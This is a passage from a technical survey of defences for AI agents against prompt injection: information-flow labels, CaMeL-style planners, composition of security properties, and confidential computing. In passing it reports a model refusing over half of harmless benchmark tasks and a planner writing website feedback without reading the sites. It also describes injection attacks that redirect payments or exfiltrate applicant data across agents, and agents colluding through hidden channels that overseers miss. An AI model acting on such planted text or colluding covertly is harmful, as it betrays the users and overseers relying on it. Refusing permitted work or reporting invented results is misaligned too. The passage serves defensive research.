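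To see whether such a strict language is usable, the team wrote an agent in it, called Randori. If Randori corrected its plan after reading a tool result from the outside world, the new plan would be untrusted, so it first practises on artificial data. It can correct its program there as often as it needs to, and only the finished program runs on the real accounts. The team tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks and, for comparison, reran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. Each of the 16 tasks ran three times without attacks. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, so the last column includes only those that did.

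| System | Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Randori did about as well as CaMeL did without them, but with only 16 distinct tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. The comparison also favours Randori because it implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model may write exceptions into the program.

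The table also shows that few attacks succeeded even without policy checks. Garby and colleagues explain that about two thirds of the task-attack combinations need a tool call that the plan would never contain. Writing the plan before reading anything is enough to stop these attacks. The banking tasks are therefore a weak test of the labels.

### Checking the plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can examine it before it does anything. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, translates the plan into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, marks which values are untrusted, and passes the result to a model checker, a tool that explores every path. One of its rules for payments is

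$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\mathrm{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\mathrm{recipient\_tainted} \lor \mathrm{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path" and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. The first invoice plan breaks this rule, and CaMeLoT would reject it before the assistant had opened the email. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can use it to write a better plan.

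CaMeLoT's rules reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. In a test of all 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, the two systems gave the same result on 81. Most of the disagreements came from CaMeL's run-time checks on readers, which CaMeLoT leaves to CaMeL. CaMeLoT's checker also assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

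Such rules can cover the order of events and things that must eventually happen. The company could require that every invoice the assistant opens ends in a payment or a referral to an employee. A monitor that only blocks calls can't ensure this. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had designed most of those plans so that CaMeL couldn't catch them.

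### Attackers who adapt, and agents with a shell

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, but a real attacker would study the defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve defences based on training or filtering also did well on fixed tests, but when researchers tailored attacks to them, most failed more than 90% of the time. They argue that defences outside the model also need to be tested against tailored attacks.

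Their own experiment was limited to attacking Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments, and did not cover CaMeL or FIDES. A language model writes and updates Progent's rules, so they tailored injections to persuade that model that the malicious action was routine and already authorised. Using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo, they measured an attack success rate of 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it when the attack was tailored. The tailored attack may have succeeded less often because its wording was less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The result is encouraging for Progent but provides little evidence of how the label-based systems would fare.

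Results were more discouraging for agents that work through a command line. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 40 programming and administration tasks and 56 attacks, in which the agent issues one shell command per turn. They tested a control modelled on CaMeL with five language models, using 200 combinations of task and attack for each. Changes in the attack success rate ranged from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.2, and none was distinguishable from chance. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks completed fell from 54% to 31.5%. Retraining worked better, with two Llama models trained to resist injection having 55% and 74% fewer successful attacks than the versions they came from.

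Nguyen and colleagues limit the finding to their own adaptation of CaMeL, which left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. It derived a policy from the user's request alone, froze it, and applied it to shell commands. The agent still read files and command output directly before choosing its next command. The adaptation therefore did not keep untrusted text away from the planner, which had defeated most attacks on the banking tasks.

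The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. A language model judged each run, with instructions to count an agent as compromised if planted text influenced its actions or decisions. An agent that tried and failed to send out a password could therefore count as compromised. The experiment still shows that adding a CaMeL-like policy to an existing coding agent doesn't give it CaMeL's protection.

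### When labels pile up

Labels can only become more restrictive as data combines, so a system that runs for long enough may end up unable to do much. This problem is called label creep, or label explosion. Suppose the assistant reads emails from two suppliers in one conversation. Only the company and supplier A may read the first email, and only the company and supplier B may read the second. Only the company may read anything the assistant writes afterwards, so the assistant can't reply to either supplier.

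*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures the loss of usefulness in a simulator, varying the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each one holds. The loss correlated strongly with the shape of the network (up to 0.96), so a designer can reduce it by choosing a good layout, although no layout removed it entirely.

Finer labels also help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label each passage by the site it came from, instead of giving one label to everything the model has read. This is difficult because a model's output may depend on any part of its input. Costa and colleagues mention one way round this, in which the system works out which messages influenced an answer and generates it again from those alone, so that the new answer needs only the labels of those messages.

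Systems also need controlled exceptions. Declassification releases particular secret data to someone who could not otherwise receive it, and endorsement lets particular untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that researchers classify releases by what is released, who may release it, where, and when. In its own design, each release works only once and is tied to one agent, one destination and one exact message, so changing the message requires a new release.

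For the invoice, the company could endorse the number that the quarantined model returns, but only if it matches an unpaid invoice from that supplier. If there are eight such invoices, an attacker who controls the email can choose among eight real debts, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. The number of bits doesn't measure the harm, because one bit that decides whether to pay €4,000,000 matters more than three that decide which small bill to pay first.

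Exceptions weaken the guarantee, but Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data in LLMbda can't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. The integrity guarantee still depends on each decision to endorse being sound.

### When the user asks the agent to obey a document

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attack replaces the file's contents with a request to pay the attacker. Both of Randori's security failures were attempts at this case. The CaMeL paper had also reported the case and placed it outside its attacker model. FIDES generally blocks such tasks because reading the file makes the conversation untrusted. Costa and colleagues count them among the tasks FIDES failed to complete, so they reduce its usefulness rather than its security.

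Noninterference requires that changing untrusted data changes no payment, but the user has asked for a payment that depends on untrusted data. The system can either refuse the payment or endorse the file, which means treating it as trusted and giving up noninterference for that payment. Better tracking wouldn't help, because the genuine file and its replacement come from the same place and have the same label. Telling them apart would require judging their contents, which would mean relying on a model again.

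So this case is best seen as marking the limit of what the property guarantees. Garby and colleagues agree, noting that four independent systems had much the same remaining failures. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only CaMeL and Randori failed on the payment file. In the other cases, the attacks put particular words into the agent's answer, such as a quotation from a hotel review, without changing what the agent did.

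The way a system grants the exception can still be a flaw. Randori's planning model writes endorsements into its own program, and nothing stops it from endorsing too much. A user who asks Randori to pay a bill in a file may not realise that this includes trusting the file's account number. Without the ability to endorse, the attack failed, but the number of legitimate tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus also fell, from 36 to 30 out of 48.

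Some tasks require untrusted text to determine an action. Narisetty and colleagues consider these the deepest open problem in this area, and note that nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure. The company can at least narrow the request so that the file determines only which unpaid invoices are paid, and the account always comes from the company's records. Replacing the file can then at worst make the company pay a real debt early. This doesn't work for a new supplier's first invoice, when no account is on file and an employee has to confirm the number some other way, such as by telephone.

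## Whether secure parts make a secure network

Each guarantee described so far covers one system, such as a payment service behind a gateway or an agent inside an interpreter. But AI services work in networks. If each service *Sᵢ* has its own security property *Pᵢ*, does the whole network have the property *P* that its owner cares about?

$$(S_1 \models P_1) \land \dots \land (S_n \models P_n) \;\overset{?}{\Longrightarrow}\; (S_1 \parallel \dots \parallel S_n) \models P$$

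Here ⊨ means "has the property" and ∥ means "running together and exchanging messages". The conclusion can be false even if every claim on the left is true. *P* may concern what several services reveal jointly, which no single *Pᵢ* covers. Each *Pᵢ* also depends on assumptions about the service's surroundings, which now include the other services.

### Two harmless outputs

Suppose a reporting service holds a secret bit *s*, which is 1 if the company is about to drop a supplier and 0 if not. The service publishes *s* ⊕ *r*, where *r* is a random bit and ⊕ gives 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones. A separate random-number service publishes *r*.

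| Secret *s* | Random *r* | Reporting service publishes | Random-number service publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reporting service publishes 0 and 1 equally often whatever the secret *s* is, so nobody can learn *s* from its output alone. The random-number service never receives *s*. But anyone who sees both outputs can learn *s*, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

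An auditor who examined either service alone would find nothing to fix. The reporting service is secure only if nobody else publishes *r*, but the random-number service is designed to publish it. Real services rarely share a random bit, but they often share a customer number, which can let someone match two sets of records that are each anonymous on their own.

### When noninterference does not compose

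Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, which keeps secrets from affecting what an observer sees, for systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) and other papers, Daryl McCullough studied whether versions of noninterference for less predictable systems still hold when those systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example using "deducibility security". A system has this property if an observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

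System X receives secret inputs and sends secret outputs at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop", then whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. Someone who hears "odd" learns nothing about the inputs, because X may have sent one more output or one fewer. System Y works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop".

Now connect them, so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and X's "stop" also goes to Y. Let *m* be the number of secret messages between them, and let *x* and *y* be the numbers of secret inputs that each receives from outside. X announces whether *m* + *x* is odd or even, and Y does the same for *m* + *y*. Since

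$$(m+x)+(m+y) \equiv x+y \pmod 2$$

the announcements differ exactly when *x* + *y* is odd, and an observer who hears them differ knows that at least one secret input arrived. The messages that hid the count in each system alone cancel out, just as *r* does in the previous example.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness. A restrictive system accepts any input at any time, and states that look alike to an observer must go on looking alike. Write ≈ between two states, or two input sequences, that differ only in their secrets. Then

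$$\sigma_1 \approx \sigma_2,\ \ \beta_1 \approx \beta_2,\ \ \sigma_1 \xrightarrow{\beta_1} \sigma_1' \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists\,\sigma_2':\ \sigma_2 \xrightarrow{\beta_2} \sigma_2' \ \text{ and }\ \sigma_2' \approx \sigma_1'$$

and a similar rule covers outputs. Y is not restrictive, because a secret input just before "stop" changes what it announces next.

Connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. The proof works because outputs that look alike from one system arrive as inputs that look alike at the other. Brackin and colleagues add that the network can include malicious programs, as long as each one receives data only at or below its secrecy level and sends data only at or above it. This suits AI services because nobody has to prove anything about a model confined this way by its connections.

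Restrictiveness is complicated to prove, so later researchers looked for simpler conditions. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) distinguishes one-way connections, in which one system feeds another, from connections with feedback. One-way connections preserve generalised noninterference, a weaker property that also originated with McCullough, but connections with feedback may not. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gives a method of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback. McLean's proposal, separability, requires that any possible secret history could accompany any possible public one. Both kinds of connection preserve separability, but it prevents public events from affecting secret ones, so a system couldn't keep a secret log of public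 activity.

Connecting two systems with feedback can create a leak that neither has alone. In McLean's example, each system prints a certain message half the time, whatever a malicious program with access to secrets does. With feedback between them, both print the message in 25% of runs if the program stays quiet, but they never both print it if the program floods them with secret input. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, which is slow but enough to leak a password over time.

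AI agents almost always involve feedback, because each tool's output influences the model's next call. The reassuring results about one-way connections therefore seldom apply to them.

### Universal composability

Cryptographers faced the same problem with protocols. Some protocols that are secure alone become insecure when as few as two copies run at once and an attacker coordinates between them. Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) defined a kind of security that a protocol keeps whatever else is running.

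The definition compares the real protocol π with an ideal version φ, in which a trusted party collects everyone's inputs and hands back only the correct outputs. An "environment" *Z* stands for everything else on the network, including other protocols and their users. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, and can exchange information with the attacker at any moment. It then guesses whether it has been dealing with π or φ. The protocol is universally composable if

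$$\forall \mathcal{A}\ \exists \mathcal{S}\ \forall Z:\quad \mathrm{EXEC}_{\pi,\mathcal{A},Z} \approx \mathrm{EXEC}_{\phi,\mathcal{S},Z}$$

where EXEC is the environment's guess, 𝒜 is an attacker on the real protocol, 𝒮 is a simulated attacker on the ideal one, and ≈ means that the guesses differ with at most negligible probability. Anything an attacker can achieve against the real protocol is then also achievable against the trusted party. A designer can prove a larger system secure using the ideal version and afterwards substitute the real protocol, and no environment will be able to tell.

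The reporting service would fail one of the theorem's conditions. Canetti's survey *Treading the Impossible* explains that a protocol's internal components must not interact directly with anyone outside it, but the random-number service supplies *r* to everybody. A generalised version of the theorem allows shared components, but only if the environment can use them too. The environment would then obtain *r*, compute *s* and detect that the reporting service is not keeping *s* secret.

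This kind of security also requires assumptions that two parties can't satisfy by themselves. A commitment, like a sealed envelope, fixes a value and hides it until it is opened. *Universally Composable Commitments* (Canetti and Fischlin, 2001) showed that two parties can't build a universally composable commitment without outside help. The simulated attacker must be able to read the value hidden in a cheat's commitment, and to make a commitment that it can later open to any value. Without some special advantage over a real cheat, any method it used would work for the cheat too. Trusted set-up, such as a random string that everyone accepts as honestly generated, provides that advantage. Kidron and Lindell (2010) note that parties can compute any function with this kind of security if they have an honest majority or trusted set-up, but that large classes of functions are impossible without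 either.

Two companies that don't trust each other have no honest majority if either one cheats. For many tasks they would need set-up from a third party, who then becomes part of the trusted base. They would also need an exact description of the ideal version of the task. They could write one for "deliver this message unaltered", but not for "summarise this email". Universal composability can therefore protect the links between agents, but not what a model does with the text it receives.

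### An injection that crosses between protected agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that are secure individually remain secure when combined. CaMeL protects one agent at a time by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans that agent's actions. They studied systems in which an orchestrator calls other agents as tools, and each agent treats its caller as its user.

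Researchers connected three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One orchestrated the work, another queried a database and the third sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted a request in the database to send the same details to an outside email address.

The database agent's plan didn't change, because its planning model never received the query's result. The orchestrator's plan didn't change either, but it inserted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent what to send. The notification agent received the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model treated the planted text as part of the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted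 by passing from one agent to another.

All three agents ran with CaMeL's policy checks off. A policy on the orchestrator's own call might have stopped the attack by blocking database text from being put into an instruction. The experiment still shows that protecting each agent's plan does not guarantee that the whole system's plan is protected.

The paper also proves that untrusted data can change an agent's plan in any tree of two or more agents where at least one tool returns such data, assuming that users can ask an agent to use one tool's result in a call to another. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, some request will make it pass the result down as an instruction. If it has a parent, the parent can receive the result and put it into a second call. The proof shows that such a request exists, not that ordinary requests will often have this effect.

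CaMeL still helps against attacks that have to take over the agent that first reads the planted text. In a test of one such attack on a database agent, none of five attempts succeeded.

### Separating instructions from data

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The child agent's planning model reads the message but not the contents of the variables, which the child's program fetches only at run time. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their labels when passed between agents. For the invoice, the message could be "Extract the amount and account number from the attached file", with the file passed as a variable.

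Each agent's plan then depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call with the called agent's plan gives one plan for the whole system, determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches run, so multi-CaMeL does not provide noninterference.

To test it, the researchers turned AgentDojo's 97 tasks into MultiAgentDojo by dividing each environment's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack for each model and design, again without policy checks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

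| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL separately in each agent had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The remaining percentages represent nine successful attacks, all of which used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL blocked that method. With 949 attempts per model, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The attacks also came from a benchmark for single agents, so they were not designed to cross the boundaries between agents. An attacker who targeted those boundaries might succeed much more often against separately protected agents.

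One test of usefulness was AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four other agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The evaluation used 112 of its 141 tasks, since the other 29 were impossible because the data didn't exist. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, separate protection reduced completion by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, whose agents have to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Results on MultiAgentDojo followed a similar pattern, although Fable 5's are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks.

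Completion scores can also hide poor work. One task asked for feedback on two people's websites. In the multi-CaMeL run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success, the planning model wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had opened the sites. It praised one site's "clean design and user-friendly interface." Planted text could not influence this feedback, but the feedback also was not based on anything on the sites.

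Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter and inherits its failure to track some indirect influences, so an untrusted value could still reach a message. The security argument also covers only trees of agents, not agents that share a memory, communicate as peers or call one another in loops.

### Collusion and cascades

Some failures do not originate in any single agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call multi-agent security "non-compositional" and attribute this to private information, shared state and network effects, among other causes. Much of their paper anticipates attacks that few people have observed, so it is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how common they are.

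Collusion is one example. Agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking traffic, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that an overseer who sees every message may still be unable to detect this. Suppose the invoice assistant has five valid payments to make and may choose their order. There are 120 possible orders, so the choice can carry almost seven bits (log₂ 120) to an accomplice who sees the payments arrive, even though every payment satisfies the payment rule. The company could close this channel by having the payment service sort the payments, but it would also have to remove every other free choice, including the wording of messages.

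In a cascade, a planted instruction spreads from agent to agent. If each affected agent passes the text to *k* others and each of those follows it with probability *p*, the average number of new victims per victim is

$$R = kp$$

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 10, *R* is 0.5, and an attack that starts with one agent affects two on average, including the first, before dying out. If the operator connects each agent to 30 others, *R* rises to 1.5 and the attack can spread through the network, even though no agent has become easier to fool. This simple model ignores overlapping contacts, but it shows why testing one agent can't establish that a network is safe.

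Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend the worst-case assumption that all compromised agents work together as one attacker. This is a demanding standard for claims in this field, because the attacker can then see and do anything that any of those agents can.

### The invoice with two companies

Suppose the firm that provides the document service in the invoice example now runs its own agent, which passes difficult scans to a subcontractor. The paying company uses multi-CaMeL, the payment rule and narrow tokens, but can't inspect anything at the firm.

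| Guarantee | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Payments go only to the account on file | Yes |
| The amount paid matches the ledger | Yes, but this is little help if the ledger's figures come from the firm |
| The firm's reply cannot add steps to the assistant's plan | Yes |
| The firm learns nothing from the ledger | Only if the assistant's requests do not depend on it |
| Planted text cannot instruct the firm's agent | No |
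| Only permitted readers see the invoice | No |

The guarantees that still hold in full are the ones the company enforces on its own machines, because they don't depend on whether the other firm is careless, dishonest or under an intruder's control.

The company can send its instruction and the invoice file in separate fields, but it can't stop the firm's agent from combining them into one prompt. The white text in the email might then take over that agent. The firm's token opens only one of the company's files, which limits the company's loss, but the firm's other customers may lose more. Similarly, a label listing the invoice's permitted readers has no effect on a machine whose owner ignores it. To rely on that label, the company would need evidence of what software the firm is running.

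Feedback can reveal information in the ledger to the firm. Suppose the assistant compares the amount that the firm extracted with the amount due, and asks for another reading if they differ. The amount due may be lower than the invoice total because of a credit note that the firm doesn't know about. The firm learns from each new request that its last figure was wrong. If the assistant also says whether the figure was too high or too low, a dishonest firm can find any whole number of euros up to 8,191 in at most 13 readings, by halving the range each time. Multi-CaMeL's separation of messages from data doesn't prevent this, because the plan already includes the branch for asking again. The company would need a secrecy policy that also covers the decision to send a request.

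A simpler solution is to remove the feedback, so that the assistant asks for only one reading and any mismatch goes to an employee. The firm then resembles the confined programs that Brackin and colleagues allow in a secure network, because it receives only what it may read and the company treats its answer as untrusted. This protects the ledger without requiring the firm to prove anything.

### Is composition what gives the phrase its meaning?

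In the ORCHIDEAS framework, Huang holds that compositionality is what gives "secure by construction" its meaning, and there is a good argument for this view. Dijkstra's method let readers trust one part of a program without rereading the whole. Most of that benefit is lost if connecting two secure services can create a leak, because their owner then has to analyse the whole network again whenever a service joins.

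It is too strong as a definition, though. A parameterised database query is secure by construction against changes to its structure, even if the program around it is not secure. The company's payment guarantee also needs no theorem about composition, because only the payment service can violate it. It is often easier to give only one component the ability to break a rule than to prove that many components together preserve it.

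Compositionality isn't enough to make a design secure either. Noninference, another property McLean studied, still holds when components are connected with feedback, but it can let secret inputs influence public outputs. Calling a design composable also means little without naming the property and the kind of connection, because the same property can hold under a one-way connection and fail with feedback.

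Huang's requirement is most useful for claims about whole networks. Anyone who claims that a network of AI services is secure by construction should state how services may connect and show that every permitted connection preserves the property. Multi-CaMeL, for example, lets no message depend on a tool's output, but this rule works only if both ends run the same kind of interpreter. In a network that strangers can join, the designer must confine them or find a way to check what they run.

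## Hardware isolation and proof of what code is running

In the invoice example, the paying company can't inspect the firm that reads its scans, and the firm may rent its machines from a cloud provider that neither can inspect. Confidential computing lets the company check some of what it would otherwise have to take on trust. A processor runs software in an isolated, encrypted area of memory and produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of which software it started there. Without attestation, even a proof that the provider's hypervisor is correct would not be enough, because the company couldn't tell whether the provider was running that hypervisor.

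Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it. Whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read the data then. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the protected software's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can move an existing service inside without rewriting it. However, they must then also trust the virtual machine's operating system.

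A language model's weights and working data also sit in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends the protected area to cover them. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its links to the processor and any other GPUs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), encrypting the processor link slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

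### One query and the parties it depends on

Suppose the document service runs in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU, on a server that the firm rents. The firm licenses its model from a developer who supplies encrypted weights. It wants the service to extract the amount and account number from an invoice.

1. The firm publishes its software and a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The hash identifies the software without showing that it is safe, so the company has to trust whoever wrote or reviewed the code.

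2. The cloud provider's hypervisor loads the virtual machine, and Intel's firmware computes a hash *m* of its initial contents, called the measurement. The provider could load different software, but *m* would then be different. The company has to trust Intel's processor and firmware to measure correctly and keep the hypervisor out.

3. The GPU produces its own signed report that it is genuine and in confidential mode. This adds Nvidia to the parties the company has to trust.

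4. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The company's software sends a random number *n*, and the processor's attestation system signs the measurement, the firmware version *v*, and a hash of *n* and the public key *pk*:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\ v,\ H(pk, n)\big)$$

The company has to trust Intel to certify only genuine processors, and each processor to keep its signing keys secret.

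5. A verifier accepts the evidence only if the signatures are valid, *m* is on a list of approved measurements, *v* is recent enough, and *n* is the number just sent, since otherwise someone could replay an old report. If the firm runs the verifier, the company is back to taking the firm's word.

6. The model developer's key server makes the same checks and then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The measurement covers the weights only if the measured software checks their hash as it loads them.

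7. The company encrypts the invoice so that only the holder of the private key matching *pk* can read it. The provider's network carries data that the provider can't read. Inside the virtual machine, the company depends on the firm's software not to log the invoice or send it elsewhere.

The cloud provider no longer has to be honest for the invoice to stay secret, although it can still refuse to run the service. The user still has to trust a lot. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, that the measured code is what the user meant to trust, that the cryptography is secure, and that the verifier works correctly.

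### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too large or complex for a phone. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the user's device as the verifier. Before sending anything, the device checks cryptographically, against a public log, that the server runs only software that Apple has published. To run a modified version, Apple would have to add it to the log, where outsiders could find it.

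The published software is meant to prevent operators from seeing users' requests. A server handles each request in memory and keeps no user data afterwards. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that this can hold only if Apple uses the servers to run models, not to train them, because training a model on user data would retain some of it. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying that it left out remote shells and interactive debugging tools, so an engineer can't log in to investigate a failure. Only pre-approved fields of logs and performance data can leave a server. According to VentureBeat, Apple also designed the system so that an attacker can't target one user without a broad attack that others could detect.

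Apple lets outsiders run its server software in a virtual machine and look for flaws, and AppleInsider reports rewards of up to $1 million. Sentry's researcher, Drinor, received $150,000 for a flaw in the first program that runs when a server starts. The program unpacked software archives without checking where their files would go, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the system. The function that should have validated each archive's configuration was empty, and checking the archive's hash was optional. Drinor supplied a configuration that made a test server send its performance data to an outside machine.

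Finding the flaw was a success for Apple's policy of outside inspection. But the faulty program was part of Apple's published software, so a matching measurement would not have revealed the flaw.

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the original requirements still apply, but users now depend on three more companies. Apple has added protections in response. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation has to rest on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor's key should not be enough to defeat it. A separate virtual machine, isolated from outside inputs, holds the attested keys.

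Apple uses more than encrypted memory to keep Google out. It also treats the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted base and applies the same publication and no-access rules to them. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that not all of these protections were in place at the announcement. Apple planned to phase them in over the summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

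### Nvidia's blueprint for other people's data centres

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture that other companies can build from. It assumes that three parties don't trust each other. The model's owner fears that the data centre's operator will copy the weights, the operator fears that a customer's program will attack its machines, and the people whose data the model processes can't be sure they can trust the owner or the operator.

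Containers that Kubernetes runs on one machine normally share the host's operating-system kernel. Nvidia's design uses Kata Containers software to put each pod, a small group of containers, in its own protected virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the encrypted software itself, so the host never handles a readable copy. An attestation agent inside the virtual machine then contacts an outside key broker and collects the evidence. The broker releases the key to the weights only if the evidence passes its checks.

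In *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, each machine combines its processor and GPU evidence into one report, and a single service verifies both together. If the service checked only the processor, the weights and prompts could still be unprotected in GPU memory.

Nvidia's design differs from Apple's mainly in that a key broker checks the evidence before releasing a model, whereas Apple's user checks it before sending a query. The broker's check directly protects the model's owner. The company with the invoice can rely on that check only if it trusts the broker's list of approved software. Otherwise, its own program must check the attestation and encrypt the invoice to the attested key. Nvidia's architecture does not protect connections between applications, and Nvidia tells developers to secure these themselves.

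### What a matching measurement leaves open

Attestation can show the company that the firm is running a particular program, but not that the program is correct. Forough and colleagues note that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will pass attestation and then produce manipulated answers. An attested tool can also return false information or harmful instructions.

Suppose the company moves the invoice assistant into a protected virtual machine. The supplier's email arrives over an encrypted link, and the processor keeps its contents secret from the cloud provider. The assistant still follows the instructions in the email's white text and sends forty ledger entries to the document service. The software measurement matches as before because the attack changed only the model's input.

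Attestation helps more with labels that another firm might ignore. If the document service runs an interpreter that enforces the invoice's list of permitted readers, the company can check the interpreter's measurement before sending the file. The interpreter would have to check any subcontractor in the same way before passing the invoice on. Even then, as Forough and colleagues observe, checking every machine in a chain shows which code each one runs, but not whether the final action is still what the user authorised.

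Their survey suggests that few researchers have applied confidential computing to agents in this fuller sense. Most of the evidence comes from single calls to a model. They compared seven representative systems against nine security goals, with these results:

| Security goal | Systems that address it directly | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inputs secret | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Keep the model secret | 3 | 1 | 3 |
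| Run the intended code | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the agent's memory secret | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Protect tool calls from tampering | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Authenticate messages | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Record where data came from | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reject stale evidence and messages | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Resist side channels | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A side channel is an indirect clue to secret data, such as how long an operation takes. The one system that directly protects memory, CAEC, does not protect tool calls. Omega, one of the two that do, comes closest to covering a whole agent but only partly protects memory.

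An agent's memory is also harder to isolate than a database. It includes saved conversations and the working data that a GPU keeps while generating an answer. Attackers exploiting a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals could reconstruct another customer's conversation from traces of this working data in shared GPU memory.

### Attacks on the hardware

Steps 2 to 4 of the query depend on the hardware protecting the secrets stored in it. Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone who controls the server can extract those secrets, sometimes with very cheap equipment.

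The physical attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the processor stores data *p* at address *a* as

$$c = E_K(a, p)$$

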